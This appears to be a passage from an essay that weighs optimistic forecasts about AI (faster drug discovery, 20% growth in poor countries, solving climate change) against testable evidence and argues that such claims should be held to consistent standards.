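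The claim is also easy to test. Of the first ten AI-discovered drugs in phase 2 trials, about 40% succeeded, close to the usual rate. Suppose 50 more finish by 2032. If AI has not improved the odds, about 20 should succeed, and chance would rarely take the number above 27. If AI has raised the success rate to 60%, about 30 should succeed. A result near 20 would be strong evidence against the hope that AI chooses better targets.

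Supporters do not always apply the same standards to successes and failures. Someone who cites Insilico's promising lung drug should also mention REC-994, which Recursion dropped. The claim that AI speeds up medical research is strongest for the early stages. The prediction that AI will compress a century of medical progress into a decade also depends on several further changes, including much faster trials, and such a compression has no precedent.

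Growth of 20% is weak as a forecast, which is one reason to treat it as the dream scenario Amodei calls it. China's 10% a year was already exceptional, and the ministers who would have to follow an AI's advice sometimes profit from ignoring it. Amodei acknowledges the bottleneck, since he doubts that AI can easily fix corrupt or badly run institutions. But he dates the growth from the arrival of powerful AI, and people could argue for years about whether that has happened, so the claim has no clear deadline.

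This claim would be the hardest to defend if optimists and pessimists were held to the same standard, because it uses East Asia's best decades as a guide to what good advice can achieve. A pessimist could just as easily pick countries that followed expert advice and stagnated, and conclude that AI advisers would ruin the countries they advised. A more modest goal, such as growth of 5% a year in poor people's incomes, would be easier to defend because many countries have grown that fast.

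"AI will solve climate change" is the weakest of the three, mainly because it is vague. Hassabis identifies a real obstacle, the failure of countries to cooperate, but he says little about what would happen after the invention. He doesn't explain who would close working coal plants, build the power lines or pay to remove carbon dioxide from the air, and he gives no date or tonnage that could prove the claim wrong. Many of the claims that Joshi collected cited no evidence, and few of the people who repeat them would accept an uncited claim that AI makes warming worse.

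Much smaller claims about the climate hold up better. For example, the International Energy Agency's estimate of what existing AI applications could save specifies the amount, the year and the industries that would have to act.
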